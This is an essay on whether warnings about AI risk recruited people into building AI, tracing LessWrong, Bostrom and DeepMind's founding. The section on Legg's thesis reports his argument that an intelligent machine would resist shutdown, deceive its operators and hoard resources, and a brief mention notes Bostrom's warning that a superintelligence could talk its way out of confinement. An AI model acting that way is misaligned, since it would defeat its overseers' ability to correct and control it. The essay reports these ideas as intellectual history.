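# Has writing about AI risk drawn people into building AI?

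## The claim and what it would take to show it

For more than two decades, a small group of writers, researchers and donors has argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic for humanity. People inside and outside the group have repeatedly complained that the warnings backfired, because they made AI sound momentous and some of the people who heard them decided to build it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted a version of this complaint on Twitter on 3 February 2023. He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely associated with the warnings, had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most intellectual tasks a person can do.

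Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023) reproduces Altman's reasons in full. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought, to find funding when AGI was far outside the range of respectable opinion.

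Altman is a better witness to some of these claims than to others. He can say what got him interested in AGI, though he doesn't name the others he includes in "many of us". He helped found OpenAI, so he has some first-hand knowledge of why it exists. He was an outsider to DeepMind's funding, but other reporting supports him. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis to his first major investor. But Altman gave no reason to think that AGI is closer as a result. Yudkowsky could have inspired the readers, found the investor and prompted the founding of OpenAI without changing when AGI arrives.

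It is also unclear how seriously Altman meant it. He added that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize", and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) points out that one can read this as trolling, since Yudkowsky has said that he cried alone late at night after the creation of OpenAI. Smoking Robot also took the post as a jab. It probably stung because there was some truth in it. But the post is one man's testimony, however often people repeat it, and it is far from a considered account of OpenAI's origins. Later writers have sometimes quoted it as if it were such an account. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, repeats the line about OpenAI, as does Alton in *The end is nigh*. Two other accounts drop "might someday" from the Nobel remark. New Statesman (2025) says Altman suggested that Yudkowsky deserves the prize, and Farrell (2025), in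 *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says Altman thinks he does.

### The people and the writing

Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade and taught himself computer science. According to DT Next, as a young man he was enchanted by the idea of machines surpassing human intelligence and wanted to build AGI himself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 to work on "friendly AI", AI that would share human values, and came to believe that the task was very hard and perhaps impossible. By 2023, according to TIME (2023), he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 99% and was calling for a total halt to developing powerful systems. He was therefore attracted to AI before he feared it, while other people's histories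 run in the opposite order.

In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog about how to reason well, and he has published hundreds of articles there on the dangers of AI. The readers and friends who gathered around his writing and the forum are called the rationalist community. Many of them found it through his fiction. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial he began in 2010, is more than 600,000 words long and uses the Harry Potter characters to teach his ideas about reasoning.

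His institute also held an annual conference on the future of AI, the Singularity Summit. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* dates it to 2006–2012. The venture capitalist Peter Thiel helped pay for the conference, according to the database LittleSis, and was an early funder of the institute.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument an academic form in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Drawing on Yudkowsky's work, Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve itself might quickly go from below human ability to above it, and that nothing guarantees its goals would match people's.

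Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. It is now a main source of funds and recruits for work on AI risk, and much of the field-building (recruiting, training, connecting and funding people) happens through it. Effective altruists and rationalists overlap heavily, but plenty of effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare and have no particular interest in LessWrong. Metz and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they treat the rationalists and the effective altruists as one community under an older and a newer name. Anyone counting how many people "from the community" work at an AI company has to decide which community they mean.

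"AI risk media" here means the books, blogs, forums, talks, videos and conferences that argue advanced AI could be catastrophic. The frontier labs are the companies training the most capable models. DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from late 2015. About fifteen people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021.

### Capabilities work and safety work

The complaint is that warnings about AI risk drew people into capabilities work, which is research or engineering whose main purpose is to make AI systems more powerful. The warnings were meant to draw people into safety work, which is research, engineering or policy work whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of AI systems.

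Designing a faster way to train a larger model is clearly capabilities work, and drafting a law on incident reporting is clearly safety work, but other jobs are harder to classify. TIME describes the field of AI alignment, which Yudkowsky helped to found, as making sure that AI systems do what their creators want. A chatbot that does what its makers want is also a better product, so an engineer who teaches a model to follow instructions may be doing both kinds of work. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of AI models in the hope that understanding a model will make it easier to control, but an engineer who can see why a model fails can also use that knowledge to make it fail less.

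A worker's motives do not determine whether the work counts as capabilities work either. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had ties to effective altruism while he led OpenAI's effort to build the language model GPT-3. That was capabilities work on the definitions above, however worried he may have been about where it led. Metz and colleagues find that, across the industry, the people who profess the most worry about AI are among the most determined to create it, on the grounds that they can be trusted with it. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, told them he saw no contradiction, because the goal was to reduce the technology's downsides, not to eliminate it or pause its development.

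Working for an AI company doesn't necessarily mean that someone is building AI. The reporter who profiled Yudkowsky says that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that the Harry Potter serial inspired their choice of career. People often have such remarks in mind when they say that risk writing feeds the labs. Yet the reporter does not say what work these employees do. If most of them work on safety, the remark counts against the complaint. Yudkowsky might not care much about the answer. He told the same reporter that some of Anthropic's employees were "noticeably better than the pack", but that this made no difference because all the companies should be shut down. On his view, a safety researcher could do harm by lending a frontier lab credibility, but that would be an effect of the job and would not change its purpose.

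### From a reader to the pace of AI

Suppose an engineer read LessWrong at nineteen and is training large models at OpenAI at twenty-six. Three things must be true before anyone can say that LessWrong sped up AI development through her.

She must have met the material and taken something from it. This is exposure, and it is usually the easy part.

For the claim to hold, the essays must have changed her decision. Their counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. This is easy to misjudge, because teenagers who enjoy long essays about intelligence and computers are the sort of people who end up in AI even without reading them. If she would have taken the same job anyway, LessWrong had no effect on her career. The essays could also have changed her decision in a way that slowed AI down. Without them, she might have gone into capabilities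 work at twenty-two instead of hesitating for four years.

The last thing to show is that her work changed the pace of AI. OpenAI has plenty of applicants, so if she had stayed away, someone else would have taken her job. Her effect therefore depends on how much better she was than that person. Founders and early investors are harder to replace than the hundredth engineer, which is why a few founding stories matter so much in the debate.

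Even when a founder is hard to replace, other companies have their own reasons to build AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper showing that a neural network could recognise common objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. According to Metz and colleagues, the Chinese internet company Baidu then offered the three of them $12 million. Hinton held an auction instead, and Google, Microsoft and DeepMind joined the bidding. DeepMind dropped out early, and Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. The large companies could see that the paper was worth money without a theory of superintelligence, so any estimate of how much writing about AI risk changed the pace of AI has to subtract what they would have done anyway.

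In the LessWrong comments on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one participant asks what evidence there is that talk of doom advances AI capabilities. The same commenter grants that OpenAI's actions sped things up, but asks whether anything else has had an effect on that scale. Another replies that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later, so the real choice was whether it came with a warning. This reply is weaker than it looks, because "sooner or later" allows for a difference of a few years in when AGI arrives, which is what the complaint is about.

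Even if LessWrong did lead to a faster OpenAI, whether the faster pace was bad is a separate question, and the answer can depend on the date. *Are short timelines actually bad?* leans towards the view that founding OpenAI did more good than harm, but leans against accelerating capabilities in 2023. One argument it gives for going faster is that if the language-model boom had come ten years later, China might have been a bigger player, and global coordination is much harder than coordination within one country.

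### Four routes

The influence could travel in several ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Writing about AI risk may draw people into building AI through its ideas. A reader becomes convinced that AGI is possible and will matter more than anything else, but disregards the advice to be careful. Altman's remark about getting people interested in AGI fits this route, and his remark about OpenAI probably does too. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote to Altman that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. If that is right, any influence Yudkowsky had on Altman's decision to start OpenAI in 2015 came through his writing or through other people.

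*Money and introductions.* People seeking funds can meet investors in communities that worry about AI. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky in 2010. A warning can also prompt an investment directly. Over lunch at SpaceX in about 2012, Hassabis told Elon Musk that his plan to escape Earth's dangers by colonising Mars would work unless superintelligent machines followed and destroyed humanity there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk had not thought of that and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

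One route is staff recruitment, in which readers, students and graduates of training programmes take jobs at the labs. According to DT Next, some young rationalists went to work for MIRI while others took jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Google. Researchers could in principle measure this route best, because people have employment histories.

*Rivalry between companies.* Someone who believes that AGI is coming and distrusts the people building it has a reason to start a competitor. Musk did so after losing his say over DeepMind, and Amodei's group left OpenAI after failing to push Altman out. In 2024 Time magazine described Safe Superintelligence as at least the third AI company of its kind founded by industry insiders, after OpenAI and Anthropic (quoted in University of Toronto, 2024). Once such companies exist, the competition can spread to people who have never read the literature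 on AI risk. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot.

### Which evidence bears on what

Asking people in interviews or surveys what influenced them is a reasonable way to learn whether they had read about AI risk, but a poorer way to learn whether the reading changed their decisions, because few people can say with confidence what they would have done otherwise.

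Documents written at the time are better evidence than later accounts of why people made their decisions. A founder's email telling a colleague why he wants to start a company shows what reason he was willing to give before he knew how things would turn out. Lawsuits have made some of these documents public. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board, released through Musk's suit against him, in which Altman reasons about discouraging others from releasing similarly powerful models and making it harder for new efforts to get funded. Executives seldom post such reasoning publicly. Private emails still need careful reading, because the writer may be flattering or managing the recipient.

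Follow-ups of graduates and counts of laboratory staff show where people ended up, but they are weak evidence of whether a programme or a book led them there unless there is also evidence of where similar people went without it. A count of safety-minded employees at a frontier lab also needs to separate those doing safety work from those doing capabilities work, and job titles do not always allow this.

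There is no direct evidence of how this writing affected the pace of AI, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without LessWrong. The effect has to be argued from comparisons: how close a rival was to the same result, how scarce money or talent was at the time, and how quickly competitors responded to a release. Testimony adds very little, and Altman's adds even less because he was writing more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, about a man who thinks OpenAI should not exist. Other witnesses have their own interests. Founders look better if concern for humanity brought them into the business, critics of the AI safety movement like the idea that it defeated itself, and field-builders who raise money on the strength of their influence find it awkward if that influence helped produce a frontier lab. Even an honest founder with a perfect memory would know why he started his company but not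 how soon someone else would have started a similar one.

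## How a warning could recruit the people it warns

The complaint holds only if some people heard that advanced AI could be catastrophic and then went to work on building it. There are at least four explanations for this seemingly strange behaviour, and they differ on who would respond to a warning this way and whether those people believed it.

### Attention hazard

Someone who warns that a machine could outwit humanity also tells the audience that such a machine is possible and would be very powerful. A listener can believe this and ignore the warning. Three years before his book on superintelligence, Bostrom (2011) described the general problem in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One kind, the attention hazard, arises when people draw attention to a potent idea,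 even if it is already public.

Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and has to work out which would serve him best. If a government talks constantly about defending against viruses, the adversary can infer, without being given a recipe, that viruses deserve a closer look than conventional explosives. Bostrom treats recipes as a separate problem, the data hazard, and gives the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example. Nobody could build AGI from a book about AI risk, so if such books contributed to capabilities work, they did it by making the goal look possible and important.

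Al-Qaeda is a well-documented case. In April 1999 its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, that despite the extreme danger of chemical and biological weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" (excerpted on 911plus from Peter Bergen's *The Osama bin Laden I Know*). He added that the enemy had repeatedly voiced concern that people could make them from easily available materials. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) concludes that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

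"Prompted" may be too strong a word. Harmouch (2026) traces al-Qaeda's work on weapons of mass destruction to a longstanding ambition, and reports that its leaders saw acquiring them as an obligation years before the attacks of September 2001. Both accounts can be right, since al-Qaeda could already have wanted such weapons when American worry drew its attention to particular ones.

The comparison with AI is weak here. Al-Qaeda was attracted by the danger because it wanted to kill people, and it learned from its enemies how it might do so cheaply. Presumably almost nobody who read LessWrong and then joined a frontier lab was hoping for a catastrophe, and they saw the danger as a drawback of the project. If a warning moved them, it changed what they thought was worth working on, which is a bigger change than choosing a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

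Lewis and colleagues also mention that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. This case is closer to AI because Japan was responding to other people's estimate of a technology's value. But rivals have reason to take a government's estimate seriously when it renounces a weapon by treaty, because it is giving something up, which a blogger doesn't do by saying that superintelligence would be powerful.

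If attention hazard is the main explanation, the effect should have been largest when few people took AGI seriously, and it should be small now that companies advertise their pursuit of it. The people affected should talk a lot about how powerful AI will be and show little interest in the danger. Lewis and colleagues also argue that publicising an easily discovered hazard does less harm when only a few sophisticated people can exploit it, since they probably know about it already. Frontier AI takes a lot of money and expertise, so the people able to build it probably didn't need Bostrom to tell them about it. Still, an expert can know about an idea for years without considering it respectable to work on.

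Bostrom accepted that studying a risk could do more harm than good, though he hoped that such work reduces risk on balance. He did not try to establish how common or serious information hazards are. In the same paper he warned that a superintelligence might talk its way out of confinement, so he evidently thought that warning worth giving.

### The careful builder

A reader can also take the whole warning seriously and decide to build AGI because of it. The reasoning has five steps:

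1. AGI is possible.
2. Someone will build it whatever I do.
3. What happens to humanity depends on who builds it first.
4. I would be more careful than the others.
5. So I should build it first.

Musk and Altman used versions of this argument when they founded OpenAI. A reader can get its first and third steps directly from the literature on AI risk. More frightening descriptions of careless developers give that reader a stronger reason to build AI before such developers do.

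The trouble is in the second step. A new company changes who is likely to win, but it can also make everyone hurry. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if the existing rival builds AGI alone, and *c* the chance if the careful newcomer builds it. If the newcomer enters, it wins with probability *q*, and the extra haste adds *d* to the risk whoever wins. Without the newcomer the risk is *r*. With the newcomer it is

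*q*(*c* + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(*r* + *d*) = *r* − *q*(*r* − *c*) + *d*.

Entering makes the world safer only if *q*(*r* − *c*) is larger than *d*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the newcomer has a 10% chance, and the newcomer wins 30% of the time. The newcomer's greater care then lowers the risk by three percentage points. If the race adds more than three points of risk, entering makes the world less safe.

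Founders have to estimate these numbers themselves, and they have an incentive to judge *c* in their own favor. If ten groups each believe that they are the most careful, at most one of them is right, but all ten have a reason to start a company. It is also hard for a founder who believes he could build AGI first to argue that *d* is zero because AGI would arrive on the same date without him. Someone capable of building it first could probably also change when it arrives.

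The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, is the obvious precedent. Bostrom recounts that many of its scientists joined because they feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. The fear turned out to be unfounded, though Bostrom considers it reasonable given what they knew at the start. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought that he had been right to join for this reason, but that he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Hitler had no bomb and that the Allies could defeat Germany without one. President Truman, not the physicists, decided to use the weapon, which suggests that careful people who build something first may still have little say over what happens to it.

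The bomb project differed from AI development in two large ways. Feynman's reason for working on the bomb had an end point, because Germany could be beaten. A company racing other companies has no such end point, and its progress gives the others a reason to continue. However, AI companies and their governments can at least try to agree on a pace, whereas no physicist could have negotiated with Hitler.

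Bostrom considers a country that has a comfortable lead in military technology but whose secrets leak faster as the gap widens. More research may only bring both sides sooner to more destructive weapons, so the country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. An AI company that wanted only to be first and careful would also slow down when it was safely ahead, and its founders would name the rival they feared. If a company speeds up while it is well ahead, fear of a careless rival can't be its only motive.

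### Excitement first, caution later

In a short satirical dialogue about the AI safety field, someone who has just learned about artificial superintelligence tells a friend that it could bring incredible material abundance with no further human effort. The friend is grateful and, after long, hard work, becomes a published AI researcher. The first speaker then objects that working on AI capabilities does more harm than good. The friend switches to safety at great personal sacrifice and is then told that he has picked the wrong safety problem.

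The friend in this story acted on the first half of an argument because nobody had given him the second half. He isn't reckless, and he has no theory about beating a careless rival. By the time he hears the second half, he has skills, colleagues and a salary that make it easier to stay. But the cost of leaving is easy to exaggerate, since most people in the field could get by without a frontier lab's salary. His earlier years may not be wasted either, because training large models teaches things that a safety researcher needs to know.

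Another of Bostrom's categories is evocation hazard, in which a vivid description sets off mental processes that the same facts in dry prose would not. If that happens with AI, stirring talks and stories about the far future should recruit more builders than technical papers do. In a third category, the danger comes from having only part of the information, so the best response may be to provide more. Further warnings should therefore help if people build AI because they heard half the argument, but they could make things worse under attention hazard, where people build it because someone pointed it out to them.

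Career histories could provide some evidence. If this explanation is right, some people should have gone into capabilities work soon after learning about superintelligence, encountered the arguments for caution later, and then moved to safety work or wished they had. Yudkowsky fits part of this pattern, since he wanted to build AGI before he feared it. A survey would have to ask what people read first and what job they had when they read the arguments for caution, because asking only whether they had read about AI risk would miss the pattern.

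### Skill and status

Writing about AI risk may also have drawn people into building AI without changing anyone's mind. Forums and conferences about AI risk attract people who are good at mathematics and programming and who like to talk about how minds work. These people get to know and learn from each other. When a lab needs engineers, it finds many of them in one place, and some take the job because it is interesting and well paid, whatever they think of Yudkowsky's arguments.

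Risk writing can also make the subject more respectable. Bostrom notes that serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots because they worry about seeming flaky, and that important areas can go unstudied as a result. According to Altman, AGI was well outside respectable opinion when DeepMind was looking for money. An academic book such as *Superintelligence* makes the subject less embarrassing for graduate students who want to study the risk, but also for investors who want to fund a lab.

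If skill is what matters, recruitment should follow the labs' demand for staff and the pay they offer, and include community members who never worried much about AI. The counterfactual effect on any one engineer would usually be small. The effect of respectability is harder to dismiss, because it could matter a great deal to an ambitious person choosing a field in 2010 but would barely show up in employment records.

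### One ideology or two camps?

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think it is a mistake to treat warning about AI and building it as separate, as everything above does. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that the race to build AGI came out of a single movement, which also contains the people who warn about it. They call the movement TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Five of these are, roughly, beliefs about enhancing human beings, settling space, creating superhuman intelligence and giving great weight to the far future. The other two, rationalism and effective altruism, are communities in which such beliefs are common.

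*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Torres's later summary, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, and puts its rise in Silicon Valley at about 2015.

On this account, the people who warn about AI and the people who build it started from the same belief that superintelligence would transform everything. It frightened some of them and excited others, and the warnings didn't recruit the builders. If so, a link between reading about AI risk and working at a frontier lab would be weak evidence of recruitment, because the same prior beliefs would explain both. The builders would still be building AI if every warning were removed from LessWrong but the enthusiasm remained.

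Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. But Brennan points out that both assume human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that AI will do much to determine its course. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

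Brennan complains that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks much of the disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human extinction within thirty years will worry about it whatever they think of longtermism.

Brennan is right about this, and it limits what the theory can explain. Shared assumptions may explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen both spend their time arguing about superintelligence, but not why one wants to stop it and the other wants to speed it up. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on what should happen next. The history of the ideas is also weak evidence about any particular founder, who may have wanted to build AGI without ever hearing of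 Russian Cosmism.

Not every company needed an ideology to invest in AI, as the 2012 auction for Hinton and his students showed. Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that wanting better image recognition is very different from wanting AGI, and that someone had to make AGI the goal. But that person might have been motivated by a warning, by the shared beliefs underlying it, or by both, and the theory provides no way to tell which.

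### Testing the explanations

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers would recruit computer science students who had read little about AI risk and randomly give each of them one of four essays, similar in length and style:

- an essay about some other area of computing
- an essay arguing that AGI is feasible and would be enormously powerful
- the same essay with an added argument that AGI could be catastrophic
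- the essay with both arguments, and a further claim that careless companies are already racing to build it

Some weeks later, the researchers would offer all the students places on several free courses, including one on training large models and one on AI safety, and record who applied for what. Applications are better evidence than students' answers about how interested they feel, and records of their first jobs would be better still.

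The researchers would compare the second group with the first to measure the effect of drawing attention to AGI, the third with the second to see whether also mentioning the danger puts people off, and the third with the first to see whether a typical warning recruits more builders than silence does. If the fourth group applied to train models more often than the third, that would support the careful-builder explanation. A fifth group could read about the promise first and the danger a month later, to test whether the order matters.

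The study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of students who read the unrelated essay applied for the course on training models, and a warning raised this to 12%. The researchers would need about 3,800 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study of a few hundred students could easily miss an effect of this size, so finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the warning had no effect.

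Even a large study would have trouble with the cases that matter most. Having students read one essay wouldn't reproduce the effect of five years on LessWrong, and students who have used ChatGPT can't encounter the idea of powerful AI the way a reader in 2008 did. The complaint is also largely about founders, who are too rare to show up in an average. If a warning put off a thousand students and inspired one person to start a frontier lab, its average effect would look reassuring.

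Historical comparisons avoid some of these problems. Bostrom cites several studies that linked news reports of high-profile suicides to later copycat suicides, a link nobody could have tested by experiment. Researchers could similarly check whether applications to AI companies or graduate programmes rose after a widely read warning. *Superintelligence* would be the natural candidate, but it came out two years after the Hinton auction, and applications may well have been rising already.

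## DeepMind's founding: a talk, a conference and an introduction

For founders, the evidence has to come from individual histories. DeepMind is the oldest of the frontier labs. One of its founders, Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had studied mathematics and statistics, heard Yudkowsky give a talk in 2000 at a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Legg later wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and met Demis Hassabis in London in 2009. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. That year Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who invested about $2 million.

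Two biographies cover much of this history. In *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, Legg dates his serious interest in superintelligence to the talk. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, draws on over thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis, according to a long summary of the book on tianpan.co (2026). Legg has also described his influences in several interviews, and he doesn't always start with Yudkowsky.

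### What Legg took from whom

In 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted to build AGI and was not yet warning of catastrophe, so he could have passed on enthusiasm for superintelligence but hardly fear of it. The talk is good evidence for Altman's claim that Yudkowsky personally got people interested in AGI, but no evidence that warnings about AI drew anyone into building it.

The setting also matters, because Legg heard the talk among people who already wanted to build a general thinking machine, and he was probably there because the idea attracted him. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalls working with Goertzel a year or so before Goertzel began planning a book about the old dream of AI. The dream was a single system that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics, and Legg suggested calling it "artificial general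 intelligence". They learned years later that the phrase had appeared in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security. Reports mention only one talk by Yudkowsky at the company, whereas Goertzel gave Legg colleagues who shared his ambition.

Legg has also credited a book, Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that around 2001, after reading it, he came to expect AGI in about 2028. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could use more of both increasingly valuable, so people would look for them. He thought it should then become possible during the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime, and he guessed that this would eventually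 unlock AGI.

The two stories are compatible. Yudkowsky may have convinced Legg that superintelligence was worth taking seriously, and Kurzweil may have told him when to expect it. Patel asked only about the date, so Legg had no reason to mention the talk. But the date probably matters more to someone choosing a career, since a person who expects superintelligence in 2300 can find it fascinating and still choose another field. Kurzweil's book was also easy to find, and Legg could well have read it without ever hearing of Yudkowsky.

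Most of the technical content of Legg's thesis came from somewhere else again. He wrote *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a theorist who had defined an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI combines a perfect method of predicting what comes next with a method of choosing the actions that bring the most reward. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but it gave Legg a way to define intelligence mathematically. He scored an agent *π* by how well it does across all computable environments *μ*:

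intelligence(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate *K* exactly, and its value depends on which machine runs the program, a choice that Legg told Patel he had never settled. But the theory suggested a way to build a general agent, which was much more useful to someone about to start an AI company than a speech about the importance of superintelligence. Legg said that someone with an extremely good predictor would be most of the way there, and would then need to add search and a reward signal.

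According to tianpan.co, Legg ended the thesis by arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would resist being switched off whatever its goal was, deceive operators who tried to constrain it and gather more resources than its task required. Yudkowsky's circle was making similar arguments by then. One Cerebral's *Can we achieve AGI by 2028?* mentions that the thesis won a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. So Legg understood the case for worrying about AI at least two years before he helped found DeepMind. In 2011, a year after founding it, he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number one risk for this century". According to tianpan.co, his estimates of the chance of catastrophe have ranged from 5% to 50%.

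The worry plainly didn't stop Legg, but it is harder to say whether it drew him in. *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated interview by Despres, is some help because Legg gave it after finishing his thesis and apparently before he had a company to promote. Asked what he would love to do before he died, he said he wanted to invent a powerful AGI that would make the world much better. He also wanted to contribute to AI safety, but thought the problem so tricky that he wasn't expecting much. Someone who had gone into AI mainly out of fear would presumably have mentioned safety first. Legg seems to have wanted to build AGI for the good it could do, while also knowing it was dangerous.

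Legg also told Despres that he might well end up applying machine learning to finance, a realistic prospect since he had held a postdoctoral post at the Swiss Finance Institute. When Despres asked which extropian values he preferred, Legg answered that he didn't know much about extropians. Extropianism is one strand of the TESCREAL movement that Gebru and Torres describe, so at least one founder of a frontier lab had taken up the goal of AGI without knowing much about that strand. This is only a weak objection to their theory, because Legg had read Kurzweil and worked with Goertzel, who both belong to the history that Gebru and Torres tell.

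### Hassabis and Suleyman

Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* that Hassabis gave up running DeepMind, by then Google DeepMind, in August 2026, after drifting away from its daily work for about a year. He seems to have wanted to build AI long before he met Legg. At a launch event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis had been obsessed with AI since his teens. At about sixteen he wrote software for *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold millions of copies. His boss offered him more than $1 million in today's money to stay, but he turned it down to study computer science at Cambridge.

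In 1998 Hassabis founded a games studio, Elixir. Its main project was a political simulation that was meant to have about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs and daily routine. According to tianpan.co, the game that came out five years later had one city and ten factions. The studio closed in 2005. According to Mallaby's account, as the blogger millicosm retells it in *Book Review*, writing rules for game characters had convinced Hassabis that hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI, so he took a doctorate in neuroscience to see how the brain produces intelligence. He found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also had trouble imagining new experiences. Mallaby thinks this finding shaped Hassabis's later conviction that an intelligent machine must be able to simulate possible futures.

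This history can be explained without Yudkowsky. A LessWrong review of the biography, *Book review*, quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Mallaby's account may be skewed, since much of his material comes from Hassabis, and successful people tend to remember their lives as leading directly to their success. But Hassabis had run the studio and started the doctorate before LessWrong existed, which is good evidence that he cared about AI for his own reasons. It is weaker evidence that he would have started a company in 2010, since a neuroscientist with a well-known result could easily have stayed in neuroscience.

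Legg may have made the difference for Hassabis. They met at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London, where Legg was a research fellow. Hardly any serious scientist would talk about AGI in 2009, but Legg had written a thesis on it. Any effect the talk in 2000 had on DeepMind came through Legg, and the effect shrinks at each step. If there was a one-in-four chance that Legg would have drifted into finance without the talk, and an even chance that Hassabis would have stayed in neuroscience without Legg, then there was a one-in-eight chance that the talk was necessary for DeepMind. I have no data behind those odds, and neither does anyone else, but it is hard to get a large number without assuming that one lecture settled the course of Legg's life.

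Suleyman's best friend was Hassabis's younger brother, and Hassabis reportedly pitched the company to Suleyman over a game of poker. Suleyman had no technical training, but had helped found a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. millicosm thinks he never believed in the talk of superintelligence. Legg is therefore the only one of the three founders known to have drawn on Yudkowsky's ideas.

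### The introduction to Thiel

Accounts of how DeepMind found its first investor include different details. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Mallaby said that Hassabis had heard rumours of real venture capitalists in California and went to the Singularity conference in San Francisco, where he met Thiel. Thiel was a strong chess player, so Hassabis didn't mention the company and instead remarked that the game is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel was interested enough to invite him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company.

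Yudkowsky doesn't appear in this version, but in millicosm's retelling of Mallaby's book, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction, while LittleSis records only that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and secured his backing. I see no real conflict, since people telling an anecdote to an audience leave characters out, and the chess remark could have come straight after the introduction. The introduction very probably happened, but the agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers probably all relied on the same few people.

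Hassabis might have met Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction. He had crossed the Atlantic to raise money, he and Legg were both speaking at a conference that Thiel helped to pay for, and he knew how to get the attention of a chess player like Thiel. Someone else could have introduced them, or Hassabis could have approached Thiel himself.

The conference would have been much harder to replace. It introduced two little-known researchers from London to one of the few rich people willing to consider an AGI company. According to the podcast The Last Invention, Silicon Valley found the subject embarrassing at the time. Mallaby describes the audience as "on the borderline between visionary and weirdo", and DeepMind needed roughly that kind of audience. Yudkowsky's largest contribution to DeepMind may therefore have been helping to create an event where such people met.

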